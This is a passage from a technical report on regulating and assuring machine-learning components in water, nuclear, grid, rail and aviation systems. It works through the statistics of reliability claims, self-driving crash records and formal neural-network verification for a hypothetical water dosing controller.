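These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk AI built into products under the EU's listed product-safety laws has until 2 August 2028. The delay does not suspend the whole Act, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out. For example, providers and operators must already take measures to support AI literacy among their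 staff.

The delay is meant to leave time for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to turn the Act's broad duties into technical requirements. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU publishes such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities will assume that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. The standards were not yet available in July 2026. A supplier who calls a controller "AI Act compliant" based on a draft has no such presumption, so the buyer should ask which published standard the claim relies on. Even a valid presumption of legal conformity would not show that the controller fails dangerously less than 2×10^-4 times a year.

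### Nuclear power

Nuclear operators face much closer review. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor, and an operator may change the plant without the NRC's prior approval only if the change passes a set of tests. A change fails one of these tests if it could make equipment important to safety malfunction with a result that the existing safety analysis does not cover. It could be hard to show that a learned component passes, because nobody can list in advance every way it might go wrong. The analyst has far fewer results to consider if a simple device limits the component's output or if the component only advises.

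Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and expects the licensee to show in a written safety case how it has met them. For complex software in a safety system, ONR looks for evidence of how well the developers worked and, separately, for evidence from independent checks on the finished product. These checks can include formal analysis and statistical testing. For a learned model, the evidence about development is weak because the model's parameters cannot be traced to requirements, so the safety case has to rely more on the independent checks.

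These two regulators and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. The paper advises developers to match their effort to the consequences of a failure and to how much the AI does without a person. It builds on established safety engineering and adds advice on human factors and on managing a model throughout its life. It does not require proof or set new legal requirements. Each country's existing licensing rules still determine whether a plant may use an AI component.

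The NRC followed in October 2024 with a contractor's study of where its own guidance might not fit AI. The study found that some guides assume a person will carry out an action. These guides can be an obstacle even if they don't mention AI, because an applicant has to explain what replaces the person. The NRC had earlier set out a scale of autonomy, from AI that offers insight to a human decision-maker to AI that acts with no human intervention. Regulators can accept AI that only advises people long before they have a method for assessing AI that acts on its own.

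### The North American grid

Few of the power grid's mandatory reliability standards require anyone to approve a particular piece of software. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and they become binding in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Violations can bring fines of more than a million dollars a day.

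Most of these standards assign duties to companies and their staff. A transmission operator must keep its part of the grid within limits and staff its control room with certified people. The company ordinarily needs no approval from NERC or FERC to add a machine-learning forecast of demand, but it remains responsible for how its staff use it.

A remedial action scheme automatically protects the grid after a disturbance, for example by disconnecting a generator within a fraction of a second. Under NERC's standard PRC-012-2, the owner must submit a new or functionally changed scheme to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid, and must resolve any reliability problems before putting it into service. The review covers what happens if a component fails or if the scheme acts when it shouldn't. A scheme that uses machine learning would have to pass the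 same review, which examines behaviour on the grid and does not require a mathematical proof about the software.

NERC's cybersecurity standards also affect learned components. For the most important control systems, an owner must test certain software changes before installing them, to make sure they don't weaken security controls. A retrained model could pass this test and still give worse advice during a heatwave, because the test doesn't measure the quality of the advice. NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in 2024, but it isn't binding. The evidence required for a model that advises operators therefore depends mostly on the company.

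### Rail

European rail regulation combines an approval process with numerical targets and prescribed methods. A company proposing a significant change must analyse the hazards of that change under EU rules called the common safety method, and an independent body assesses the analysis. National safety authorities then authorise trackside equipment, while the EU Agency for Railways authorises trains that will cross borders. For a technical failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the common safety method allows a rate of at most 10^-9 per operating hour. That is stricter than the 2.3×10^-9 per hour that the dosing controller would need if it had no other safeguard behind it.

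The railway software standard EN 50128, and EN 50716, which replaced it in 2023, grade development techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). EN 50128 marks formal proof as "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4, so developers of critical signalling software can omit it only if they justify the alternative.

EN 50128 also lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults while software runs, and recommends against it at every level from SIL 1 up. That entry doesn't establish whether a trained model with fixed parameters is acceptable. But the rest of the standard assumes that developers refine written requirements into code, so a supplier could not simply follow it for a camera system trained to detect obstacles on the track. The usual solution is to leave the safety function to conventional interlocking, the logic that prevents conflicting train movements, but this doesn't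 help if only the camera can detect a fallen tree.

In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration relies more on outcomes. A railway that introduces a new processor-based signalling product must submit a safety plan showing, with a high degree of confidence, that the product won't be riskier than what it replaces. This requirement resembles the GAMAB rule and depends just as much on good records of the old system.

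The AI Act's high-risk duties apply only indirectly to products covered by the EU's rail and aviation safety laws. The EU must take those duties into account when it writes further rules under those laws.

### Aviation and air traffic control

Aviation has gone furthest in writing rules for learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and some air traffic equipment, while national authorities oversee many air traffic service providers.

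EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relationship to the human user. Level 0 AI gathers or analyses information with no link to decisions. Level 1 AI assists a person, and Level 2 AI makes decisions or acts under human oversight. Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The dosing controller would be at about Level 2 while an operator watches it properly, and closer to Level 3 when nobody does.

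EASA expects the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and how much people rely on the AI. For a machine learning system, the evidence should cover the requirements, the quality and representativeness of the data, robustness tests and performance within the declared operating domain, and it should be linked to the aviation safety assessment. EASA also asks whether the tests include abnormal and edge cases, what the system must not be used for, and whether the human role is realistic when things go wrong, and it warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough. A development tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks its output.

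EASA's summary of its approach does not mention formal proof, but in 2023 the agency published a report with Collins Aerospace on using formal methods to assure learned systems. An applicant can offer a proof as part of the evidence, though EASA does not require one.

The binding rules for AI in aviation are unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), partly in response to the AI Act. They cover AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual parts of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared by September. EASA's terms of reference for the work list the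 regulations on air traffic management, controller licensing and ground equipment among those affected, so air traffic control will have to wait for the second proposal.

According to a summary by the website 120magl, EASA's first proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in use. EASA's June 2026 concept paper already goes beyond those limits, covering Level 3 automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Ryan reports that EASA foresees operations where the human user may be remote or absent.

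Two industry standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are writing a companion standard that explains how to produce the evidence. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a draft for both aircraft and air traffic systems. Developers first assess the hazards of the whole system, as usual. They then draw a boundary around the model and the data processing it needs, and treat everything inside as one "machine learning constituent". They must meet a set of objectives for it, whose number and rigour depend on how serious a failure would be.

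The first edition will cover only supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before deployment. Aviation grades software by development assurance level, from A, the strictest, down to E. Developers may not use the draft for anything above level C, or above the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. This excludes many of the functions whose failure would matter most. For instance, makers of current airborne collision avoidance equipment generally develop its software to level B, so they could not use the first edition for a learned replacement at that level.

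The draft's ceiling is less protective in small aircraft. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that a function whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A on a large passenger aircraft, but may need only level C on many light ones. The ceiling alone could therefore admit a learned component with a catastrophic failure mode in a light aircraft. An applicant has to check both limits, because EASA's proposed specifications would still exclude such a component if 120magl's summary is right.

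EUROCAE wants authorities to recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance, an accepted way for applicants to meet the rules. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target for publication slipped from June 2026 to the third quarter. In December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Material on reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

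### One standard for all sectors, or one for each

The EU's legislators made the main case for a horizontal standard, which applies across industries, when they passed the AI Act. A company that sells the same forecasting model to a water utility and a power company should not have to prove the quality of its data in two unrelated ways. Sectors without their own AI programme, including most of the water industry, would otherwise have no AI standard to follow. NIST similarly hopes its profile will align definitions so that sectors can work together. The draft TS 22440 is meant to do the same for functional safety.

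In aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE take a different view, presenting ED-324 as a way to fill the gap that machine learning creates without disturbing the standards that already govern whole aircraft systems. CISA's complaint about standards designed for business computing supports this view, because general rules can omit requirements that matter in a plant, such as whether an answer arrives in time to move a valve. The EU has also made some concessions in the Omnibus, which contains a mechanism for sector-specific relief and treats machinery separately.

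EASA describes its first proposal as a horizontal framework for all of aviation, as Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports, and will later adapt it to each area. When EASA presented this approach to Asia-Pacific authorities, it advised them to share terms and questions but not to copy one regulatory model unchanged.

That division of work makes sense for infrastructure generally. Records of where data came from, which conditions the data cover and how a model changed are much the same across sectors, but the tolerable failure rate depends on the particular plant. A horizontal standard that set one accuracy figure for every "safety component" would be too strict for some plants and dangerously lax for others.

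### Prescribing methods, or prescribing outcomes

Another disagreement is about what rules should control. The rail software standards prescribe methods, so an assessor can check before operation whether a developer used them, and a small supplier knows what to do. Daniels and Tudor, who doubt that software failure rates mean much, would also rely on methods, especially formal ones. But methods for hand-written code give little help with a trained model, and a developer can follow every prescribed method and still build something unsafe.

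ONR's goals, the American rules on drinking water and rail signalling, and much of ED-324 focus on outcomes. SAE International and EUROCAE call their draft of ED-324 "objective based" and say that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Focusing on outcomes leaves room for new techniques, but it relies on tests that include rare conditions and count the errors that can hurt people.

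Outcome rules can also be hard for newcomers to apply. EUROCAE reports that companies with little certification experience, particularly in the drone industry, find the objectives of the existing software standard abstract and struggle to turn them into engineering work. In response, another EUROCAE group is writing a lighter standard for lower-risk software.

Outcomes alone are not enough for very strict targets, because a regulator can't wait 114,000 years to see whether a signalling function meets a target of 10^-9 failures an hour. Prescribing methods is not enough either, because, as Littlewood and Strigini argue, good methods do not establish a low failure rate. A sensible rule for a learned component would therefore set a required outcome for the whole plant and prescribe methods for the evidence an assessor can inspect, such as hazard analysis, data records and tests of switching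 back to conventional control.

### How the sectors compare

| Sector or rule | Who approves the component | Main evidence | Formal proof | Legal force and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, United States | Usually the owner; states review substantial plant changes | Water that stays within legal limits | Not mentioned | Limits bind, but do not address AI |
| Operational technology, CISA guidance | The owner | Staged tests, human intervention points, a way back to conventional control | Not mentioned | Voluntary; published December 2025 |
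| Critical infrastructure, NIST profile | The owner | Still to be written | "Verifiable performance guarantees" given as one example | Voluntary; concept note of April 2026 |
| Water, energy and road traffic, EU AI Act | The provider, normally by self-assessment | Risk management, data quality, documentation, oversight, accuracy and robustness | Not required | Binding; high-risk duties start 2 December 2027 |
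| Nuclear: US, UK and Canada | National regulator, or the licensee for changes within set limits | Safety analysis; in the UK, also independent checks of complex software | Possible evidence, not a general requirement | Licensing rules bind; joint AI paper of 2024 does not |
| Grid, United States | Usually the owner; reliability coordinator for remedial action schemes | Compliance with reliability standards; review of how a scheme can fail | Not required | NERC standards bind once FERC approves them; white paper on AI does not |
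| Rail, EU | National authority or EU Agency for Railways, after independent assessment | Hazard analysis, failure-rate targets, graded software methods | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 in EN 50128 | Safety method binds; software standards usually serve as accepted practice |
| Aviation and air traffic, EU | EASA or a national authority | Data quality, robustness tests, link to the safety assessment | Optional | General safety rules bind; AI specifications still a proposal in September 2026 |
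| Aviation, ARP6983/ED-324 | No approval role; authorities may accept it as a means of compliance | Objectives graded by severity, up to level C | Not a stated condition | Draft in December 2026 |

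## What testing and operating records can show

Most of the rules in the last section leave an owner or assessor to judge whether a component is reliable enough. The easiest evidence to collect is a record of the component running without trouble. The longer the record, the stricter the reliability claim it can support. A few decades of operation can support a modest claim about the controller at the water works, but no practical length of operation can support the strictest claims.

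### How much failure-free running a claim needs

Suppose the learned controller fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ times a year, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for T years without a dangerous failure is then

e^(−λT).

To rule out a rate of λ or worse with 95 percent confidence, an assessor needs a run so long that a controller that bad would have had at most a 5 percent chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives

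T = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

With the operator and the shut-off behind the controller, the limit is 0.1 failures a year, so the assessor needs 30 controller-years (one controller running for one year is one controller-year) without a dangerous failure. K-water's 43 plants would accumulate that in a little over eight months if they all ran the same controller. Without the shut-off, the limit is 2×10^-4 failures a year, so the assessor needs 15,000 controller-years, which would take the 43 plants about 350 years.

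The shut-off is much easier to test because engineers can create the demands themselves. To show that it fails on no more than one demand in 500, they need about 1,500 correct responses in a row. At ten minutes a test, that takes 250 hours.

Each dangerous failure lengthens the required run, from 30 controller-years with none to 47 with one and 63 with two. A controller that fails at exactly the target rate of 0.1 times a year has only a 5 percent chance of completing 30 years without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 percent chance. A developer who expects to pass the test therefore has to build a controller that fails much less often than the target rate.

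### Starting from ignorance

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what an observer should expect next from a program, knowing only that it has run for a time t0 without failing. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a weight for each possible failure rate (the prior distribution) and revises the weights as evidence arrives.

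To represent ignorance, they gave every rate λ the same weight. After a time t0 without failure, the weights become t0·e^(−λt0). High rates lose most of their weight, because a program that bad would probably have failed already. The chance of surviving a further time t at any given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the new weights gives

P(no failure in the next t) = ∫ t0·e^(−λt0)·e^(−λt) dλ = t0 ÷ (t + t0).

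If an observer knows only that a system has run for some time without failure, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failure is one half. On that evidence alone, a controller that has run for 30 years without a dangerous failure has a 97 percent chance of getting through the next year, a 75 percent chance of getting through the next ten years, and a 50 percent chance of getting through the next thirty. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure.

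Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since hardly anyone knows so little. They therefore consider an observer who already has some beliefs about the program. This observer wants an even chance that it will run for a million hours (114 years) without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours (six weeks). In one of their examples, a test with no failures raises the observer's confidence from 45.8 percent to the required 50 percent, so most of that confidence comes from what the observer believed before the test.

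Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reaches the same conclusion without Bayesian methods. Its example is a flight system with a permitted failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of 10^10 hours between failures. Testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

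Fixing faults during the test doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the early failures of one experimental program. They estimated that it would meet the target once its developers had removed 23 bugs, but that finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later one takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

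One practical response is to limit how much reliability analysts can claim for a system. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under the guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry at the time, analysts could never assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Both of the shut-off's targets at the works, 2×10^-3 with the operator's help and 2×10^-4 without it, are within that limit.

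### Using only the prior beliefs an assessor can defend

If testing supports only a small part of a strong claim, the rest has to come from prior confidence, which is how strongly an assessor believes a component is reliable before seeing the results. A proof or experience with similar products can add to this confidence. A good development method adds less than its users tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n past uses, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or about 92 percent after ten successes.

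An ordinary Bayesian calculation also requires an assessor to say how likely every possible failure rate is before seeing the data, and no assessor has opinions that detailed. People usually use a convenient formula instead. This does little harm when there are plenty of data, but the formula can largely determine the answer when there are few or no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor start from a partial belief about the failure rate instead of a full prior distribution. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) let the assessor state one belief, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that belief. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim, so anyone who accepts the stated belief and the model of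 failures should be at least that confident.

For a run without failures, the worst distribution is simple. It puts the whole 90 percent at ε, the highest rate the belief allows, and the other 10 percent just above p, the limit the assessor wants to claim. A controller slightly worse than p is the hardest kind of bad controller to expose. If θ is the prior confidence and T is the running time, the confidence after the test is

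θe^(−εT) ÷ [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)].

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for T gives

T = [ln(19) + ln((1 − θ) ÷ θ)] ÷ (p − ε).

The table applies the formula to the works, for an assessor with a prior belief that the controller is at least 100 times better than the target.

| Prior confidence | Controller-years to claim 0.1 failures a year | Controller-years to claim 2×10^-4 a year |
|---|---|---|
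| 10 percent | 52 | 26,000 |
| 50 percent | 30 | 14,900 |
| 90 percent | 7.5 | 3,800 |
| Classical calculation, no prior | 30 | 15,000 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the required testing to a quarter, which helps considerably with the modest claim. For the strict claim, the 43 plants would still need 88 years to accumulate 3,800 controller-years. An assessor who started at 95 percent confidence would need no testing, which is a good reason to examine the basis for such a figure. No amount of failure-free operation can support a claim better than ε, because the assessor gave no grounds for believing a better one.

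Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence in a self-driving car could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional means. The equivalent at the works would be the shut-off. But an assessor would count the shut-off twice by using it to justify confidence in the controller and then multiplying the controller's failure probability by the shut-off's.

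An assessment is also only sure to be conservative for the question it was calculated to answer. The distribution that is worst for one question may not be worst for another, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing it produces answers that err towards optimism. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the worst case for a different question, the chance that software will handle its next m demands correctly, and found that it requires different distributions. The assessor should therefore settle the claim before calculating the worst case for it.

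### What a coarse failure record hides

Even a cautious method can give overconfident answers if the log leaves out what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or steps in. The monitor can be wrong by stepping in needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, and a coarse log doesn't record which of these errors occurred. In their example, the assessor starts with 90 percent confidence that the monitor is wrong in at most 1.09×10^-10 of its decisions, and needs 95 percent confidence in a chosen limit after the test.

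The coarse and detailed logs support the same claim until something fails. Suppose the monitor makes about 9×10^11 correct decisions and then a wrong one. An assessor with the coarse log calculates that about 10^10 more correct decisions will restore the lost confidence. An assessor who knows which kind of error it was, and uses that knowledge, calculates that it will take about 10^13, a thousand times as many.

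That larger figure assumes that each kind of error has a minimum probability, however small (10^-15 in the example). If the assessor can't justify a minimum, no finite number of correct decisions is enough. The stated beliefs then allow that a good monitor never makes the kind of error that just happened, and if so, that one error shows that this monitor isn't good. This problem doesn't arise with the coarse log, because the error could have been of the other kind, which a good monitor could make.

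The infinite gap depends on an extreme belief, and Salako and Muhammad chose their targets for illustration. A water company therefore shouldn't use their numbers, but the remedy still applies. If nobody can recover the missing detail, the assessor should repeat the calculation for every possible split between the kinds of failure and use the lowest result. Keeping a better log is easier. At the works, each entry should record whether the controller overdosed or underdosed, for how long, and in what water.

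### The driving record

Among safety-critical uses of machine learning, self-driving cars have the largest operating record. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-driving vehicles had covered about 300 million miles in the United States by the end of 2025, about 170 million of them by Waymo, the robotaxi company.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the 3 ÷ λ calculation to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation using conservative Bayesian inference and found that an assessor who was already 90 percent sure that the cars were 100 times safer than people needed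 only 69 million miles, while one who was 10 percent sure needed 476 million.

At that time, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles. By the end of June 2026, it had driven about 271 million without a human driver, in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 percent. For all crashes causing injury, it calculates 841 fewer, a reduction of 82 percent.

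The first of these results implies about 58 serious crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though three is a small number. The upper 95 percent limit for a count of three is just under eight, which would still be a reduction of about 87 percent if the human benchmark is right.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a separate analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 percent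 fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

The record provides much less evidence about deaths alone. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so human drivers would have had three or four deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would barely support the claim that Waymo is no worse than human drivers, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To show that deaths had fallen by 80 percent, roughly as injuries have, Waymo would need nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death. Even if its cars were that much safer, they would probably fail this test, because they would still be expected to have about three deaths over that distance.

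Researchers can reasonably infer deaths from injuries if both have the same causes in the same proportions, but driverless cars don't crash in the same ways as people. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction in one study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. A fleet could eliminate most ordinary crashes and still have a rare, lethal fault of its own. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that catastrophic crashes are rare and that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

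At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 271 million miles is about 1,550 years of continuous driving, only a tenth of the 15,000 controller-years that the water works' controller would need without its shut-off. Driving is also easier to assess than dosing, because minor crashes are common enough to count and millions of human drivers provide a benchmark. A water company could count near misses, such as each time the residual approaches the edge of its band, but it would have to show that near misses predict overdoses. It should also publish its running hours along with its failures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out that researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that release their mileage.

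### Where the assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume that future conditions will resemble those in the record. Littlewood and Strigini insist that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, not of the product alone. Waymo has a large record, but its results still vary by city. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports that the gap with human drivers is widest in Phoenix. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin is the exception to the favourable average.

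Zhao and colleagues calculated how much further driving a car needs to support the same safety claim in a new city. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the claim carries over without further driving. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, the car needs about 19 million more miles in the second city. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, well over twice the distance that was enough in the first, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the first city only. A controller that moves from one river to another faces the same problem, and could need much more operation on the second river if the assessor believes only that the two are fairly similar.

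The trials must also be independent. If 43 plants in one country run for a year and no severe storm arrives, the company has 43 controller-years of records but has learned almost nothing about how the controllers perform in storms. Adding plants in the same weather doesn't help much. To assess the storm hazard, it makes more sense to count separate storms than controller-years.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what happens when an assessor suspects that one test result affects the next. In one example, the assessor begins 75 percent confident that the software fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to claim that it fails on at most one in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, confidence in the claim rises with every success. If the assessor has any doubt about this, confidence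 rises at first but eventually falls, because an extremely long run without failures may mean that the tests are too easy or that the testers are missing failures.

Software simple enough to have no faults is an exception. An assessor who starts with 70 percent confidence that a nuclear protection system is perfect never loses confidence in this way, but doubt about independence still limits how confident the assessor can become. With a 5 percent suspicion that failures cluster, worst-case confidence never exceeds about 93 percent, however long the test. Salako and Zhao don't expect driving software that relies on machine learning to be free of faults, and nobody should expect it of the dosing controller either, but the exception might apply to the shut-off. These are worst cases, and testers can reduce the doubt about independence by drawing test cases at random from realistic conditions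 and resetting the system between them.

The component also has to stay the same. A retrained model is strictly a new component, and how much of the old record still applies to it is a separate problem. Car makers typically update their software during road testing, so a long record probably mixes several versions.

Operating records can only show failures that were detected. If the shared sensor at the works wrongly shows a normal residual during an overdose, the log will show normal operation, so the company needs regular laboratory samples to check the record. Salako and Muhammad point out that when an operator steps in, the intervention changes the later events that an assessor would have used to judge whether it was necessary. If the operator cuts the dose and the residual stays in the band, the controller may have been about to fail or about to correct itself. It is safer to count the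 event as a dangerous failure unless a reconstruction gives good reason not to.

### Simulation and rare events

Simulation can shorten testing for systems that receive inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to meet their flight target if each test took a tenth of a second. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, while one that handles an input every hour would need 32 years. They thought that this seldom helps in practice, because flight controls are fast, slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers must also check every answer.

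The dosing controller is a favourable case for testing in simulation. At one dose every five minutes, 15,000 controller-years contain about 1.6 billion doses. If each dose takes a tenth of a second to simulate, one computer would finish in five years and 100 computers in 18 days. The software can also check the results automatically by testing whether the simulated residual stays inside the band.

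The simulator limits this method. A program built from K-water's one to three years of records could generate 15,000 years of weather, but it would only be rearranging those few years and would contain no information about a chemical spill that happens once in a century. If its equations are wrong for very dirty water, the controller could pass every simulated storm and fail in the first real one. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, argues more generally that when a specification misses some feature of the real world, fast tests against that specification miss it too. Simulated years are therefore not equivalent to real ones. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 for each mile on the road. Zhao and colleagues accept such evidence only as far as the simulation can be trusted.

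Testers can use their time better by concentrating on rare conditions. In importance sampling, they test rare cases more often than those cases occur in operation, then correct for this by giving each rare-case result less weight. If storms occur in 0.07 percent of operating hours but half of the test hours, a failure in a storm counts as about 0.0014 of a failure.

This can greatly reduce the amount of testing required. Suppose one six-hour storm a year causes all of the controller's dangerous failures. To support the claim of 2×10^-4 failures a year, testers would need 15,000 simulated storms without a failure. That is 90,000 hours of simulated operation instead of 15,000 years, which is more than 1,400 times as long. The number of storms needed rises with the number assumed to occur each year, so three a year would require 45,000. The method also doesn't measure failures on calm days or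 in conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

The best use of scarce real data may therefore be to check the simulator. The company can keep several recorded storms out of the model's training and the simulator's construction, then check whether the simulated residual follows the real one. This comparison can reveal large errors in how the simulator models storm water, though a handful of storms is too few to establish a failure rate.

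### Whether the software has to be that reliable

Bishop accepts that testing can usually demonstrate failure rates no lower than around 10^-4 to 10^-5 an hour, but argues that software can be far more reliable than that. If each of 100 critical systems on every airliner really caused catastrophes at a rate of 10^-4 an hour, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. At the time, there were about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes. However, this evidence doesn't help a regulator who must decide before the software flies.

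His explanation for why safety may not require ultra-reliable software has two parts. Other safeguards prevent most failures from becoming accidents, and engineers fix a fault once it has shown itself. Suppose the software contains N dangerous faults, each failure leads to a successful fix with probability p_fix, and each failure causes an accident with probability p_acc. A fault then causes 1 ÷ p_fix failures on average before it disappears, so over the whole life of the fleet

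expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc ÷ p_fix.

The formula does not include the failure rate, because a frequent fault does its limited damage early and a rare one does it late or never.

Bishop's aviation example assumes one dangerous fault, a one in ten chance of fixing it after each failure, and a one in a thousand chance that a failure causes an accident. If the airlines ground the fleet during each repair attempt, the bound is 0.01 accidents over the fleet's lifetime. If they keep flying and each repair takes three months, the bound rises to 0.021. Spread over five years of growing use, that is about 1.3×10^-9 accidents an hour, which is close to the aviation target even though testing had shown the software to be no better than 10^-4 failures an hour. Without repairs, the rate would be 10^-7 accidents an hour.

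The same formula gives a useful result for the water works. The operator misses one failure in ten and the shut-off fails on one demand in 500, so p_acc is 2×10^-4. With five dangerous faults and an even chance of fixing each one after a failure, the company should expect at most 0.002 overdoses over the life of the whole fleet. The tolerable frequency is 2×10^-5 a year, which allows 0.017 overdoses across 43 plants in 20 years, so the controller passes. With 50 faults and a one in ten chance of a fix, the bound rises to 0.1 and the controller does not pass.

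Nobody knows which of these cases describes a learned controller. Bishop suggests estimating N from experience with similar systems, but a trained model has no list of separate faults to count. He also assumes that repairs create no new faults, but retraining a model to handle one kind of water can change how it doses another. His bound requires safeguards that work when the software fails, and the shared sensor makes that doubtful. The bound also limits the average risk over the fleet's life, so the first towns to use the controller could face more danger than later ones. Bishop acknowledged that regulators and safety standards did not accept this kind of argument, and he thought it might work better as support for another argument.

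An operator can still make the assumptions more realistic. After a dangerous failure in cold, cloudy water, the company could immediately set all 43 plants to use conventional control whenever the water is cold and cloudy, and leave the model unchanged. This prevents the failure from recurring in those conditions and avoids the risk that retraining will create a new fault elsewhere.

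## What a formal proof guarantees and what it leaves out

Testing can't support the strictest claims about the dosing controller. A formal proof can go further because it also covers readings that no plant has recorded. A computer may finish the proof in seconds. If the controller is a small neural network, current tools can probably prove useful facts about its output. Even with those facts proven, the safety of the town's water depends mostly on things outside the network.

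### How a verifier reaches an answer

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs D (for the controller, all readings within the normal ranges) and a property φ of the output (such as a maximum pump rate). It tries either to prove that φ holds for every input in D or to find an input in D that violates φ.

A network with one input is enough to show the method:

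y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

ReLU(z), a common building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that y never exceeds 1. (It doesn't, because y is just x without its sign, but the verifier has to work from the formula.)

The verifier starts by bounding each layer in turn. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1, because it allows both terms to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

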